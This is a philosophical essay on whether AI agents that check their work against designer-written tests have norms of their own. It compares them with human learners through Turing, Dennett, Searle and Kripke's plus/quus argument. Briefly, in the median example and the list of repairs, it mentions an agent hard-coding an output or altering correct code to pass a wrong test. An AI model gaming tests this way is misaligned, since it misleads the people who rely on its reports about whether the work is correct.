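# Inherited norms in people and AI agents: does checking against a designer's test differ from following a rule one was taught?

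## What does it mean to say that an AI agent only applies its designers' standards?

An AI agent is a computer system, today usually built around a large language model, that works through a task in many steps without a person directing each one. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic, describes agents as working over many turns, calling tools, changing the state of a system and adapting to intermediate results. Much of this work depends on a *verifier*, any procedure that returns a verdict on an AI system's output. A *test-checking agent* runs its output against a verifier and revises it until the verdict is favourable.

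An AI agent that checks its work against a test can be described generously as trying to get its work right and correcting its own mistakes. On a deflationary description, its designers decided beforehand what would count as right, wrote it into the test, and built a machine that keeps changing its output until the test passes. The deflationary description leads to the *charge of borrowed standards*: the agent has no norms of its own, because other people set the standard in the test. A *norm* here is a standard by which a performance counts as correct or incorrect. The charge is about machines, but it depends on older questions about what it is to follow a rule, and people also learn most of their rules from someone else.

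### One run of a coding agent

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to write a function called `median`. According to its documentation, the function returns the middle value of a list of numbers in order of size and, for lists of even length, the mean of the two middle values. The user also supplies two unit tests. A unit test is a small program that calls a piece of code on a fixed input and compares the result with a fixed expected value:

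- `median([3,1,2])` should equal 2.
- `median([1,2,3,4])` should equal 2.5.

The agent's first attempt sorts the list and returns the item at position *n*/2, rounded down, where *n* is the length of the list and positions start from zero. For the three-item list that is position 1, which holds 2, and the test passes. For the four-item list it is position 2, which holds 3, the upper of the two middle values. The test fails and prints a line with the expected value, 2.5, and the actual one, 3. That line is added to the language model's input for its next step. The model then revises the code so that, if *n* is even, it adds the items at positions *n*/2 − 1 and *n*/2 and divides by two. The four-item list now gives (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5, both tests pass, and the agent stops.

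The verifier contains only two inputs, their expected values and a comparison, and it reports whether the function passed and, if not, how far off the result was. It has no information about which line of code is at fault or why 2.5 is the right answer, and it doesn't contain the rule in the documentation. The tests are correct, but they cover only some of the cases the standard applies to. A function that returned the ordinary average would pass both, since the average of 3, 1 and 2 is 2 and the average of 1, 2, 3 and 4 is 2.5. On 1, 2 and 9, that function would return 4, while the median is 2.

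The agent does everything else in the run. It writes the draft, treats the mismatch as a fault in the code, traces the fault to lists of even length, and makes a repair that fits both the documentation and the expected result of 2.5. A line that returned 2.5 for the input 1, 2, 3, 4 and changed nothing else would also have passed.

The agent does not determine which answers count as correct. Nothing it does during the run makes 2.5 correct and 3 incorrect, and this fact is the starting point for the charge that it only applies its designers' standards.

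### Kinds of verifier, and when the verdict arrives

Anthropic's developer documentation lists string matching, grading by code and grading by a language model among the ways to automate an evaluation. Unit tests are a form of grading by code. Mathematics has proof checkers, such as Lean. A person or a model writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language, and a small core program checks that every step follows by the permitted rules. A Lean proof that `median` never returns a number larger than the largest item would cover every non-empty list, whereas each unit test covers a single list. Lean cannot check whether the formal statement captures what people meant by the theorem.

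Many tasks, such as writing a tactful letter, have no exact check, so developers use a trained grader, a model that judges another model's output. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) gives the simplest form, in which the grader takes a prompt and a response and returns 1 or 0. This grader is often a language model prompted to answer Yes or No. Because one verdict for a whole response is coarse, the same paper also breaks an instruction into a checklist and has the grader judge each item. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) gives each criterion a positive or negative weight, so a response can lose points for unwanted behaviour. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) scores a response by the weighted share of criteria it meets, with separate weights for hard rules and looser principles. For example, if there are two hard rules weighted 2 each and one principle weighted 1, a response that meets one hard rule and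 the principle scores (2 + 1)/(4 + 1), or 0.6.

A trained grader can misjudge the case it is grading, while a correct unit test cannot. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* distinguishes the grader that supplies rewards from a "golden" grader that evaluates the results, and treats both as imperfect approximations of an unattainable oracle. It adds that agreement with the golden grader does not establish that a judgment is true.

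A grader's standard also comes from people less directly than a unit test's does. Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Human annotators rank a model's outputs, and a separate reward model learns to predict the rankings and then gives each text a single score. In *Soft-SVeRL*, a language model writes the checklist from the instruction. So the people who build a system need not have written, or even seen, the criteria it meets on a given task, though those criteria still come indirectly from people.

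Developers can use a verifier in training, or an agent can consult one while it works. In training, the verdict becomes a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make well-rewarded outputs more probable. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) compares one such method to a culinary critic who cannot cook but has acquired good taste, and whose judgments train a cook. Once training ends, the parameters stay fixed until someone trains the model again. In the `median` run, the model receives the verdict as text, which changes only the next draft. In a new session, the same model could make the same mistake with even-length lists.

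In practice, training and consultation overlap. An agent that responds to a failed test by fixing its code very probably does so because training rewarded code that passed tests. Moving the criteria inside the model does not change their source either. The subtitle of *Think-with-Rubrics* describes a move from external evaluator to internal guidance, but the method's reinforcement-learning stage still uses a separate grader, which its developers trained to match a dataset of reference labels.

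### Norms, regularities and rules

A norm differs from a regularity, which is a pattern in what people or things do. Suppose nine out of ten `median` functions on a programming forum return the upper middle value for lists of even length. That regularity would help predict what the next function on the forum does, but all nine functions would still be wrong under the documentation above. A norm still applies when it is violated, whereas a regularity with enough exceptions is no longer a regularity. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama treat intentional behaviour as normative because it can succeed or fail.

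This distinction is pressing for language models because they learn from statistics about text. *Technohybridism* (2026) accepts much of the objection that distributions of usage "are not norms", but replies that human language use already embodies norms, so a model picks up a statistical trace of them, though its outputs have no authority to settle what those norms are. That seems right, but it leaves open whether a model that has learned something about correctness from thousands of code reviews thereby has a norm.

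*Acting in accord with a rule* means behaving as the rule says, whether or not the rule plays any part in the behaviour. *Following a rule* means doing what it says because one takes it to determine what is correct. The averaging function above acts in accord with the rule for medians on both test inputs, but the rule plays no part in its calculation. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, reports a similar contrast from the literature on moral agency, where sceptics deny that current AI systems can act for reasons rather than in accordance with them. Sarma compares a courtroom recording with a witness, since both may produce the same accurate sentence but only the witness has an obligation to keep or break.

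The revised `median` function accords with the rule, but it is less clear whether the agent *followed* the rule in writing it. The accord was no accident, because the documentation was in the model's input and the failed test prompted the repair. But following a rule requires more than being causally influenced by it. A thermostat's setting helps control how a room is heated, yet few would say that the thermostat takes 20 degrees to be the correct temperature. A rule-follower has to take the rule to determine what is correct, and philosophers disagree about what that involves.

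### Error that a system can detect for itself

One way to set a higher standard than a thermostat meets is to require that a system can detect its own errors. In *The Interactivist Model* (*Synthese*, 2009), the philosopher Mark Bickhard says that any theory of representation, that is, of how one thing can be about another, must allow for *system-detectable error*. He means that an agent can find out, "however fallibly and occasionally", that one of its own representations is wrong. This condition is lenient in allowing detection to be rare and unreliable, but demanding in requiring the system itself to do it.

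In *Interaction and Representation*, Bickhard argues that an animal or machine that cannot detect its own errors cannot use them to guide its behaviour or really learn. His example is a frog whose internal state for flies is set off by a pebble. On some theories, that state represents flies because of the frog's evolutionary history, so it is false when a pebble triggers it. A biologist who knows that history can tell that the frog is in error. The frog cannot, because it has no access to the history and no way to compare it with the pebble, so the error exists only for an observer.

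His own solution doesn't require an observer. A system can indicate that an interaction is possible, along with an internal state that the interaction ought to end in. The system starts the interaction and either enters that state or doesn't. Either result is, in his words, "a functional fact in the system, available to influence further processing". The system needs no outside view of itself because the anticipated and actual states are both internal to it.

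A failed test looks much like a case of this. The agent's first draft presupposes that the item at position *n*/2 is the median of every list. Running the tests is an interaction with an anticipated result, a pass. The actual result is a failure, which enters the model's input and is available to influence further processing. The model then uses it to write a draft that handles even-length lists. The run also partly answers a complaint in *Transforming Agency* that language models can often identify errors in their earlier outputs if someone asks, but never "realize" a mistake unless prompted. Here the failed test is the prompt, so no person has to ask.

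The fit is imperfect because whether the system detects its own error depends on what counts as the system. The whole loop of model, code and tests does detect it, but the comparison of 3 with 2.5 happened outside the language model. Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, take the narrower view and hold that language models cannot evaluate their outputs without "outsourcing evaluation to external signals". The choice of boundary may matter little, since the failure message is in the model's input by the time the model has to respond to it.

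The expected value is a harder problem because it came from the test file. Bickhard has in mind anticipations that belong to the system, and he derives the system's norms from its work of maintaining itself. But the condition as he defines it concerns who detects the error, not who set the standard. An agent could therefore meet it and still be open to the objection that it only applies its designers' standards.

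### The charge as an argument

The criticism that an AI agent only applies its designers' standards predates today's coding agents. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2017) raised it about computational creativity, the study of programs that make things such as art or games. They argued that these programs generally cannot explain why they are being creative without eventually referring to their designer's values and goals. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that language agents generate goals and break them into sub-goals, but denies them full autonomy because their behaviour traces back to a human-written prompt. *Transforming Agency* bases the criticism on the loss function, the measure of error that drives training, which it describes as "completely extrinsic" to the system's operations.

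Rafiee and Sutton give the clearest version of this claim because they separate whether an agent can evaluate its own behaviour from whether the criteria of success come from the agent or from outside. They ask both questions about the main families of AI system.

| Kind of system | How it evaluates its own behaviour | Where the criteria come from |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | It does not; people's labels determine correctness | The dataset and its labels |
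| Symbolic planning | It checks whether stated conditions hold, usually yes or no | Goals that people specify in advance |
| Control systems | They track their distance from a target at each moment | A target or cost function from outside |
| Reinforcement learning | The agent assesses whole courses of action, delayed effects included | A reward function from outside |
| Intrinsic motivation | The agent generates internal rewards, for instance for learning progress | Less rigidly fixed in advance, but still not the agent's own organisation |

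The middle column improves a good deal on the way down, while the right-hand one hardly moves until the last row. Rafiee and Sutton place large language models with supervised learning. The `median` agent sits awkwardly there. It has a fixed pass condition, as a planner does, and it uses the size of a miss to adjust the next attempt, as a control system does. So the complaint that it cannot evaluate its own behaviour looks weak, and the charge has to rest on where the criteria come from. Set out in steps:

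1. Every standard by which a test-checking agent counts its output as correct or incorrect is a standard in its verifier.
2. The standards in the verifier come from others, such as designers, users or annotators.
3. A standard that comes from others is not the system's own. *(This premise carries the weight.)*
4. A system has norms of its own only if at least one of the standards it applies is its own.
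5. Therefore, a test-checking agent has no norms of its own.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and premise 4 is close to a definition. Premise 1 is false as it stands, because the `median` agent also had the documentation, and a model can criticise a draft without a test. A defender of the charge can repair the premise by adding the agent's instructions, and everything the model retains from training, to the list of places where its standards may be found. The repair works, but it counts everything the agent has learned as borrowed, so premise 3 must now hold for all of it.

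A similar problem arises for premise 2. Agents sometimes write their own tests, and a language model wrote the checklists in *Soft-SVeRL*. The defender will reply that the model was following someone else's instruction and using abilities that someone else trained. But that reply works only if whatever an agent derives from other people's material remains theirs, which is premise 3 again.

Two related objections do not depend on premise 3. Sarma argues that a system whose every step maximises a single score cannot treat any boundary as non-negotiable. This argument would apply equally to an agent that wrote its own reward function. Fenoglio argues that norms remain with humans because only humans currently take part in a practice where others can challenge and sanction them.

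The argument gives no reason to accept premise 3. Some enactivists, who understand thought and perception through an organism's active dealings with its environment, do have a reason, since they trace norms to a living thing's need to keep itself going. Without that reason, the premise confuses where a standard came from with whose standard it now is. Rafiee and Sutton ask whether criteria "arise from the agent itself or are imposed externally", which leaves out criteria that come from outside and that the agent then adopts. A town that copies its neighbour's fire code word for word has its own fire code once its council adopts it. It is not obvious what would count as adoption in a coding agent, or whether anything would. Under premise 3 this question doesn't arise, because a standard's origin settles whose it is.

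## If borrowed standards do not count, do people have norms of their own?

The charge of borrowed standards assumes that a standard that comes from others is not a system's own. This assumption is not specific to machines, so it should also apply to people. Suppose a teacher shows Ana how to add in columns. Ana adds 47 and 38, forgets to carry the one, and writes 75. Then she checks the sum as her teacher recommended, by subtracting 38 from her answer. She gets 37 instead of 47, looks for the mistake, and corrects her answer to 85.

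Ana has done much the same as the coding agent did with `median`. Her teacher supplied both the standard for sums and the method of checking them, and nothing Ana did made 85 correct and 75 incorrect. The *parity reply* to the charge starts from cases like hers:

1. Ana got the standard by which she counts sums as correct or incorrect from other people.
2. If a standard that comes from others is not one's own, then addition is not a norm of Ana's own.
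3. The same goes for everyone who learned to add from someone else, and for spelling, proof, carpentry and anything else that people learn in this way.
4. Therefore, either the premise about origins is false, or people have no norms of their own in any of these areas.

If someone is more confident that competent adults have their own norms of arithmetic than that a norm's origin determines whose it is, they will give up the claim about origins. Without that claim, the charge that borrowed standards do not count fails.

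A defender of the charge could restrict the premise to machines. She would then have to explain why origins matter for a machine and not for a child, and her argument would depend on that explanation instead of the premise. Tracing a norm back to its inventor does not help either. On that view, the inventor of carrying had a norm for it, and every schoolteacher since has only borrowed one. The designers of AI systems would be borrowers too. The user who wrote 2.5 into the `median` test learned what a median is from somebody else, so if origins determine ownership, the norm is not hers either, and the charge is wrong about who owns it.

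A better answer relies on the charge's wording, which requires only that *at least one* of a system's standards be its own. People may have some standards that nobody taught them. An infant finds some tastes bad and some noises alarming before anyone can instruct it. Ana would then have a few norms of her own, although addition would not be among them. This answer concedes a lot, because people learn arithmetic, proof and programming from others, and these are the areas where agents check their work. The untaught standards also come from outside the person, through natural selection, and it is not obvious that this makes them any more the person's own than standards learned from a teacher.

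### Turing on teaching

In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, the mathematician Alan Turing argued that human intelligence can realise its potential only with suitable education. He observed that people absorb techniques from others for the first twenty years of their lives. Much of the report is about teaching machines in a similar way.

Two years later Turing (1950) used the point against an objection from Ada Lovelace. In 1842 she had described the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, and written that it had no pretensions to originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. One variant of her objection is that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing replied by asking who could be certain that his own original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching".

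His question shows that the objector has assumed, without checking, that people would pass the test that machines fail. It doesn't show that machines originate anything. Lovelace was also writing about originality, which differs from having norms. Ana's sums are entirely unoriginal, and she may still have a norm of addition. But the two objections share a structure, so the question about the seed applies to both. The defender of the charge needs to claim that everything an agent works out from other people's material still belongs to those people. If that is true, then everything Ana ever works out from what her teachers told her belongs to her teachers.

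Turing also proposed building a machine like a child's mind and then educating it. In his simplest version, a reward makes the events that led up to it more likely to recur, and a punishment makes them less likely. Present-day reinforcement learning works on the same principle. He thought this could be only part of an education, because the number of rewards and punishments limits how much information they can give the pupil. A pupil who had to find one line of verse among 1,024 candidates from yes-or-no verdicts could need ten verdicts for that line alone. So he wanted the teacher to be able to give instructions in a language as well.

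In Turing's example, the machine has stored two statements as well established: the teacher says to do the homework now, and everything the teacher says is true. From these it derives an instruction to do the homework, which it is built to carry out. The teacher's authority is one of the stored statements. Turing adds that not all such instructions need to come from authority. The machine might produce some itself, for instance by generalising from experience, such as an instruction not to use a method once a quicker one is known. If the defender calls this growth from the seed, she has to say the same of a carpenter who finds a quicker way to cut a joint.

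*Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the paper in which he made these proposals, also distinguishes two kinds of mistake. In an error of functioning, a mechanical or electrical fault makes the machine behave differently from how its designers intended. In an error of conclusion, the machine may work exactly as they intended and still print a falsehood such as "0 = 1". So the designers' intentions do not settle whether the output is right, because a machine that fulfills them can still be wrong by the rules of arithmetic. But according to the paper, errors of conclusion arise only when some meaning is attached to the machine's output. If only the machine's users attach that meaning, then its false equations are false only for them, and it has made no mistake by any standard of its own.

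### Original and derived intentionality

Beliefs, sentences and maps are about things, and philosophers call this feature *intentionality*. The term does not refer specifically to intending to act. Intentionality matters for norms because anything that is about something can be wrong about it. A map that shows a river in the wrong place is mistaken only because it is a map of that river. If a machine's designers determine what its states are about, they also determine when those states are wrong.

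The philosopher John Searle explained the distinction between *intrinsic* and *derived* intentionality in 1992 with three sentences, which Cappelen and Dever (2025) quote in *Going Whole Hog*, a book-length defence of the view that language models think and understand. A person who truly says that she is thirsty reports a state with intrinsic intentionality, since thirst involves a desire to drink. If she says that her lawn is thirsty, she is speaking figuratively, because the lawn has no such state. The French sentence "j'ai grand soif" means that the speaker is very thirsty, but its intentionality is derived, because it has that meaning only through the way people use it. Many writers use *original* for intrinsic.

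Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, takes up the philosopher John Haugeland's discussion of the distinction, using an encyclopedia as an example. An encyclopedia contains information about thousands of things, but only because people made it for their own use. Suppose someone puts its text into a computer and adds a program that answers typed questions. The result may seem to converse, but it is still a tool, and its makers gave it its only goal, which is to answer questions correctly. A chess computer has the more aggressive goal of beating its opponent, but that goal came from its makers too. This is very nearly the charge of borrowed standards, made four decades earlier. Dennett remarks that it persuades many people although "it is not really an argument", and he tries to show what it would commit them to.

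### The coin-tester in Panama

Dennett's first case is a vending machine in the United States with a device that tests coins. When someone inserts a quarter, the device enters a physical state, which he labels Q, and accepts the coin. Some metal slugs have the physical properties the device responds to, so they put it into the same state. People will naturally say that the device has mistaken the slug for a quarter. This counts as a mistake only because the people who built, own and use the machine want it to collect quarters, since nothing in the mechanism itself makes quarters the right objects.

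Now someone ships the device to Panama. Between 1966 and 1984 Panama issued quarter-balboa coins that standard vending machines could not tell from U.S. quarters, because American mints struck them from the same stock. Nothing inside the device has changed, and it still enters the same physical state for the same objects. But its new owner wants balboas, so accepting a quarter-balboa, which used to be an error, is now correct, and accepting a U.S. quarter is now an error.

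Dennett asks what the device's state means when it accepts its first balboa. If the owner of the local drinks franchise chose the device because it could detect balboas, the first acceptance is already correct. If the device reached Panama by accident, the first acceptance means nothing, although people may soon put the device to use. A counter inside it recording its ten years of American service would make no difference.

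Believers in original intentionality can agree with all of this. Saul Kripke, for example, held that whether a machine malfunctions depends on what its designer intended. They disagree with Dennett about people. Suppose a man called Jones is taken to a planet whose animals look exactly like horses but belong to another kind. Jones looks at one and has the thought he would express with the word "horse". Believers in original intentionality hold that there is a fact about which kind of animal he takes himself to see, and so about whether he is mistaken, even if nobody could discover it. Dennett interprets Jones by the same rules he applies to the coin-tester, and where those rules do not settle the question, he thinks there is nothing further to find out.

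A user could change what counts as an error for the `median` agent, as the move to Panama did for the coin-tester. For lists of even length, some software returns the lower of the two middle values. If the user rewrote the documentation and the test to follow that convention, 2.5 would become an error and 2 the right answer, even though the model had not changed. The same thing happens to people, although it looks like a mark of a merely borrowed standard. A German who wrote *daß* spelled the word correctly until the 1996 reform took effect and misspelled it afterwards, without having changed at all. Unlike the coin-tester, the writer can hear of the reform and adapt to it or complain about it. The `median` agent is a less clear case, because the new documentation would enter its input and change what it writes.

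### The robot built to reach 2401

The coin-tester might lack standards of its own only because it is so simple. Dennett's second case is a machine as complicated as anyone likes. You want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to lie in a hibernation capsule until 2401. The capsule needs energy and protection for some four hundred years, and you cannot count on distant descendants to look after it. A fixed installation could not move out of the way if someone decided to build a road through it, so you put the capsule inside a giant robot that can move, find energy and avoid danger.

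You will be asleep, so the robot has to make its own plans. Other people may have built similar robots, so it may have to compete with them for fuel or form alliances with them. It needs to monitor its own states, learn from its errors and set subsidiary goals, some of which could occupy it for a century. Another robot might talk it into a project that harms you. Yet all its goals derive from your wish to wake up in 2401. If artefacts have only derived intentionality, this robot only behaves *as if* it planned and decided, and no improvement in its engineering could change that.

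Dennett then points out that people fit the same description. The biologist Richard Dawkins had described living bodies as survival machines for their genes, and if he was right, natural selection originally built human beings to preserve those genes. Human interests have since diverged from those of the genes, just as the robot's projects may diverge from yours. Anyone who concludes that the robot's intentionality is derived must therefore conclude the same about human intentionality. Dennett accepts this, writing that a shopping list in the head has no more intrinsic intentionality than one on paper. He infers that intentionality can be both derived and real, so human thoughts are still about something, and calling a machine's intentionality "derived" is no longer an effective criticism.

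Dennett considers the objection that you designed the robot with foresight, whereas natural selection has no foresight and genes have no desires. He replies that selection can favour a feature for a reason that nothing represents. For example, a newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest. Selection favoured this behaviour because it removes competitors for food, but the chick presumably doesn't know that. The chain of derivation has to end somewhere, and Dennett accepts that it ends in a process that represents nothing.

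Dennett (1994), in *Postscript, 1994*, was surprised that philosophers dismissed or ignored this suggestion as too radical, since nobody contests the biology behind it. But a critic can accept the biology and still reject the suggestion. Natural selection has no purposes in the ordinary sense, so the standards it produced are not its own. If an infant's aversion to bitter tastes is not the infant's standard, it is hard to say whose it could be. This reply seems fair for *untaught* standards, but it doesn't help with addition, because Ana's teacher did have purposes and knew what she was teaching. A defender of the charge can therefore count a few innate norms as people's own, but still has to exclude nearly everything they learn at school.

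Fred Dretske, another of Dennett's opponents, thought that an artefact could not have original intentionality when it was made but might acquire some by learning. As it responded to its surroundings over time, its internal states would gain functions that no engineer had assigned. Jerry Fodor objected that nobody can say when an animal's training period stops and its mistakes begin to count. In this respect language models fit Dretske's proposal better than animals do, since their developers end training at a definite point. But developers also choose the training rewards, so it is unclear how far the resulting functions are unassigned. Either way, a defender of the charge who adopts Dretske's view is no longer objecting to training as such.

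Dennett's comparison brings out one real difference between artefacts and organisms. No manual records what human eyes or human thoughts are for, but something like a manual exists for some AI systems. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) sets out in detail the values and behaviour the company intends its Claude models to have, and the company uses it in training. The document records what the developer wanted, and Anthropic warns that the model's behaviour might not always match. Dennett has a similar case, in which a man sets out to make a pocket watch and produces a useless watch that is a superb paperweight. The maker's intention is a fact about the object's history, and people can still dispute what the object is. Likewise, the constitution does not settle whose norms the model applies, because it could describe either a model that has taken over its developer's standards or one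 that merely behaves in accord with them.

### Quarks and language models

Cappelen and Dever discuss several claims that ChatGPT lacks something a mind requires, including the claim that it has only derived intentionality. They quote the philosopher Emma Borg, who grants that what language models write is meaningful but suspects that, without original intentionality, it makes no sense to say that they understand or think.

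Cappelen and Dever's counterexample is a woman called Alex who thinks that quarks come in three colours. Alex could not think about quarks at all until she learned that part of the language. Her thought is about quarks because she thinks it in a sentence that was already about quarks. So the content of her belief came from other speakers, and by Borg's standard it looks derived. What Alex sees and hears doesn't depend on language, but Cappelen and Dever argue that those contents also have an outside source, because evolution selected her perceptual systems to represent certain things. They present this as a general lesson of *externalism*, the view that what a thought is about often depends on facts beyond the thinker.

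A critic could still insist that Alex's belief is intrinsically about quarks, and they go through four grounds for saying so.

| Why Alex's belief might count as intrinsic | Their answer about language models |
|---|---|
| Outside sources are compatible with intrinsic intentionality | The same account of outside sources applies to ChatGPT |
| It is a belief, and all beliefs have intrinsic intentionality | Language models have beliefs too, so theirs qualify |
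| Alex decides what to believe and uses language only to express it | Without some further argument, models decide just as much |
| Alex could use the words with another meaning | A model can also adopt a new meaning if someone asks |

These answers differ in strength. The one about outside sources seems right, because it asks only for consistency. The answer about belief will not convince anyone who doubts that language models have beliefs, and the dispute began with such doubts. On deciding what to believe, Cappelen and Dever offer no evidence and leave the critic to find a difference. On new meanings, a critic may reply that Alex can change her usage without being asked. The last three answers all raise the question of whether the model can do what Alex does, and the origin of her concepts is no longer at issue. Cappelen and Dever make a similar reply about goals, which parents often instil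 in children and which are still the children's own.

They also acknowledge the limits of such arguments, saying that readers should probably have fairly low confidence in their preferred theories on these disputed matters. They are far more confident that ChatGPT understands a question such as "What is the capital of France?", and they build their positive case on such observations. The comparison with Alex removes an objection to that case but cannot replace it.

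### What parity leaves open

If the premise about origins is false, a standard that came from others can be a system's own, but it does not follow that any AI agent has made one its own. If the coding agent had norms just because its standards, like people's, came from others, a thermostat would have norms too, since its setting came from someone else just as Ana's method of adding did.

Two people can also learn from the same teacher with very different results. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) describe a student who does well on his tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on tests from other instructors. Perhaps he cheated, or memorised the answers to the tutor's reused questions. If he had sat next to Ana in class, his standard would have had the same source as hers, but only Ana would have learned to add, so the source of their standard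 cannot explain the difference between them.

Grzankowski and colleagues use the student to illustrate one way to argue against minds in language models, which is to show that good performance breaks down when the task changes. Another way, which they call the *etiological strategy* (from the Greek for cause), uses a model's causal history to explain its behaviour without attributing a mind to it. They conclude that neither strategy is decisive, and they defend only the modest view that people may, subject to counter-evidence, attribute undemanding states such as beliefs and desires to language models. The charge of borrowed standards also appeals to history, but its complaint is that the standard came from someone else. Parity is a reply only to that complaint. Someone making an etiological argument can point out that a model learned by predicting text and a child did not, and parity provides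 no immediate reply to a difference of that sort.

The parity reply ends in a dilemma, and a sceptic can respond by keeping the premise about origins and concluding that neither people nor agents have norms of their own. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* contains an earlier argument that leaves the same two options. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said that no machine equals a brain until it writes a sonnet because of emotions it has felt, and knows that it has written it. Turing replied that, on the most extreme version of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and that the same goes for other people. He expected Jefferson to drop the demand rather than doubt that anyone else thinks. The reply works on Jefferson because he would find that doubt intolerable, but it would not persuade someone who is willing to live with it.

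Doubting that people have norms of their own is easier to live with than doubting that other people have minds. One could hold that addition belongs to a community, or to nobody, and that individuals only conform to it more or less well. But anyone who holds this can no longer criticise machines for lacking norms of their own, since people would lack them too. They also need another way to describe the difference between Ana and the student who memorised his answers, because people usually describe it by saying that Ana has made the method her own.

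### Five ways to repair the charge

A defender who finds scepticism too expensive can amend the premise. On the amended version, a standard that comes from others becomes a learner's own only if the learner meets a further condition, and test-checking agents fail to meet it. The parity reply limits what the condition can be. Ordinary pupils have to meet it for the norms that they are supposed to have, or the original problem returns. It must also bear on what it is to own a standard. Being human would separate Ana from the agent perfectly well, but it would explain nothing unless someone said what it is about human beings that matters. There are five serious candidates:

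1. **The learner takes the standard as binding.** When Ana gets 37 instead of 47, she takes herself to have made a mistake. She doesn't merely go on to produce a different number. Turing contrasted rules of conduct, such as stopping at red lights, on which a person can act and of which she can be conscious, with laws of behaviour, such as that a man squeaks if you pinch him. The coding agent treats a failed test as a sign of a fault in its code, but that might be a complicated squeak.

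2. **The learner has standing in the practice.** If Ana grows up to work in a shop and gives a customer too little change, the customer can demand the difference from her. People can ask her to explain her sums, hold her to her word and dismiss her for carelessness. When the coding agent delivers a faulty function, the complaint usually goes to the user who accepted it or the company that supplied it.

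3. **The learner can read and enforce a group's norms.** Children notice how things are done in a new classroom, often without instruction, and tell each other off for doing them wrongly. Ana may correct a classmate's subtraction although nobody asked her to. A test-checking agent might apply a standard that someone has written down for it and still be unable to pick one up from a group or hold others to it.

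4. **The learner can correct the standard or go on without it.** Suppose that the answers at the back of Ana's textbook give 75 for 47 + 38. She can work the sum again and decide that the book is wrong, and she can continue to add if she loses the book. Suppose likewise that the test file for `median` expected 3 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4. An agent that cared only about passing would change correct code to return 3, while one with a better grasp of medians would report the test.

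5. **The learner has something at stake.** A shopkeeper who cannot add may lose her business, and an animal that misjudges what is edible may die. The model behind the coding agent continues to exist in the same form whether the tests pass or fail, and it isn't clear that either result is good or bad for it.

Even among people, it is possible to meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. A bored clerk may not care whether his ledger is accurate and still be answerable for every figure in it. A bacterium has its survival at stake but cannot do arithmetic. A six-year-old who has just learned to carry digits will probably trust the textbook over her own correct answer, so if owning a norm requires the ability to overrule one's sources, beginners do not own the norms they are learning. That may be true, but it means that learners acquire ownership gradually. A defender of the charge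 who accepts this can no longer claim that agents have no norms of their own merely because they started with someone else's.

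## What makes one continuation of a rule correct for a pupil or a machine?

We could tell Ana apart from the student who memorised his tutor's answers by giving them both sums from a different teacher. But any set of tests is finite, so there will always be sums that Ana has never done. Saying that she has learned *addition* implies that the rule she learned makes one answer to each of those sums correct too. If nothing about Ana makes that true, there is no definite norm for her to own or to borrow.

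Ludwig Wittgenstein raised this problem in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). In §185, a teacher has trained a pupil to write number series on command. At the order "+2" the pupil writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, and he does well in exercises up to 1000. When the teacher asks him to go further, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. She objects that he should be adding two, and he answers that he went on in the same way as before. Perhaps he naturally understood the order as other people would understand "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000".

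The teacher probably never thought about the pupil writing 1002 after 1000, though she will want to say that she meant him to. She cannot have thought about every step, because there are infinitely many. Her examples don't determine the correct continuation either. *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (Ghojogh and Ghojogh, 2026) illustrates this with the series 2, 4, 8. Someone who doubles each number continues with 16, and someone who alternately adds 2 and 4 continues with 10. The formula 1165*n*³ − 6989*n*² + 12814*n* − 6988 also gives 2, 4 and 8 for *n* = 1, 2 and 3, and its next value is 7004.

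The teacher could rule out 7004 by stating the formula she has in mind, but the pupil could misunderstand how to apply it, just as he misunderstood "+2". In §201 Wittgenstein states the resulting paradox that no rule could determine what to do, because "every course of action can be made out to accord with the rule". By the same reasoning, every action could also conflict with the rule, so there would be neither accord nor conflict.

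### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke developed these remarks into a sharper argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He presented it as the problem that struck him in reading Wittgenstein, and he attributed it to an imaginary sceptic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* point out that he did not endorse the argument.

Suppose that Ana has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. The sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, *quus*:

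- *x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57;
- *x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise.

On this suggestion, Ana was right to say that 47 and 38 make 85, because plus and quus give the same answer for those numbers. But if she wants to keep using the word as she has so far, she should now answer 5.

The sceptic accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125, but asks what makes it true that Ana meant *plus*. He admits that his suggestion is wild and no doubt false, but if it is false, some fact about her must make it false. He isn't questioning her memory or suggesting that she was careless, and he lets her cite any fact, including facts about her private thoughts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* separates two demands on such a fact. It must make it true that she meant plus and not quus, and it must determine that 125 is the answer she *ought* to give, not just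 the one she will give.

Ana's past use of "plus" cannot do this, since every sum she has done fits both functions. Having worked with bigger numbers wouldn't help, because the sceptic could raise the threshold in his definition from 57 to a number she has never reached.

She might appeal to what went through her mind, such as a picture of two piles of counters sliding together or a small 1 above the tens column. Such a picture fits addition, but it also fits quaddition for small numbers, and nothing in it shows how to apply it to 68. Words have the same problem, since, as Feser (2012) observes in *Kripke contra computationalism*, even if she had thought "I mean plus, not quus", the sceptic would ask what she meant by that.

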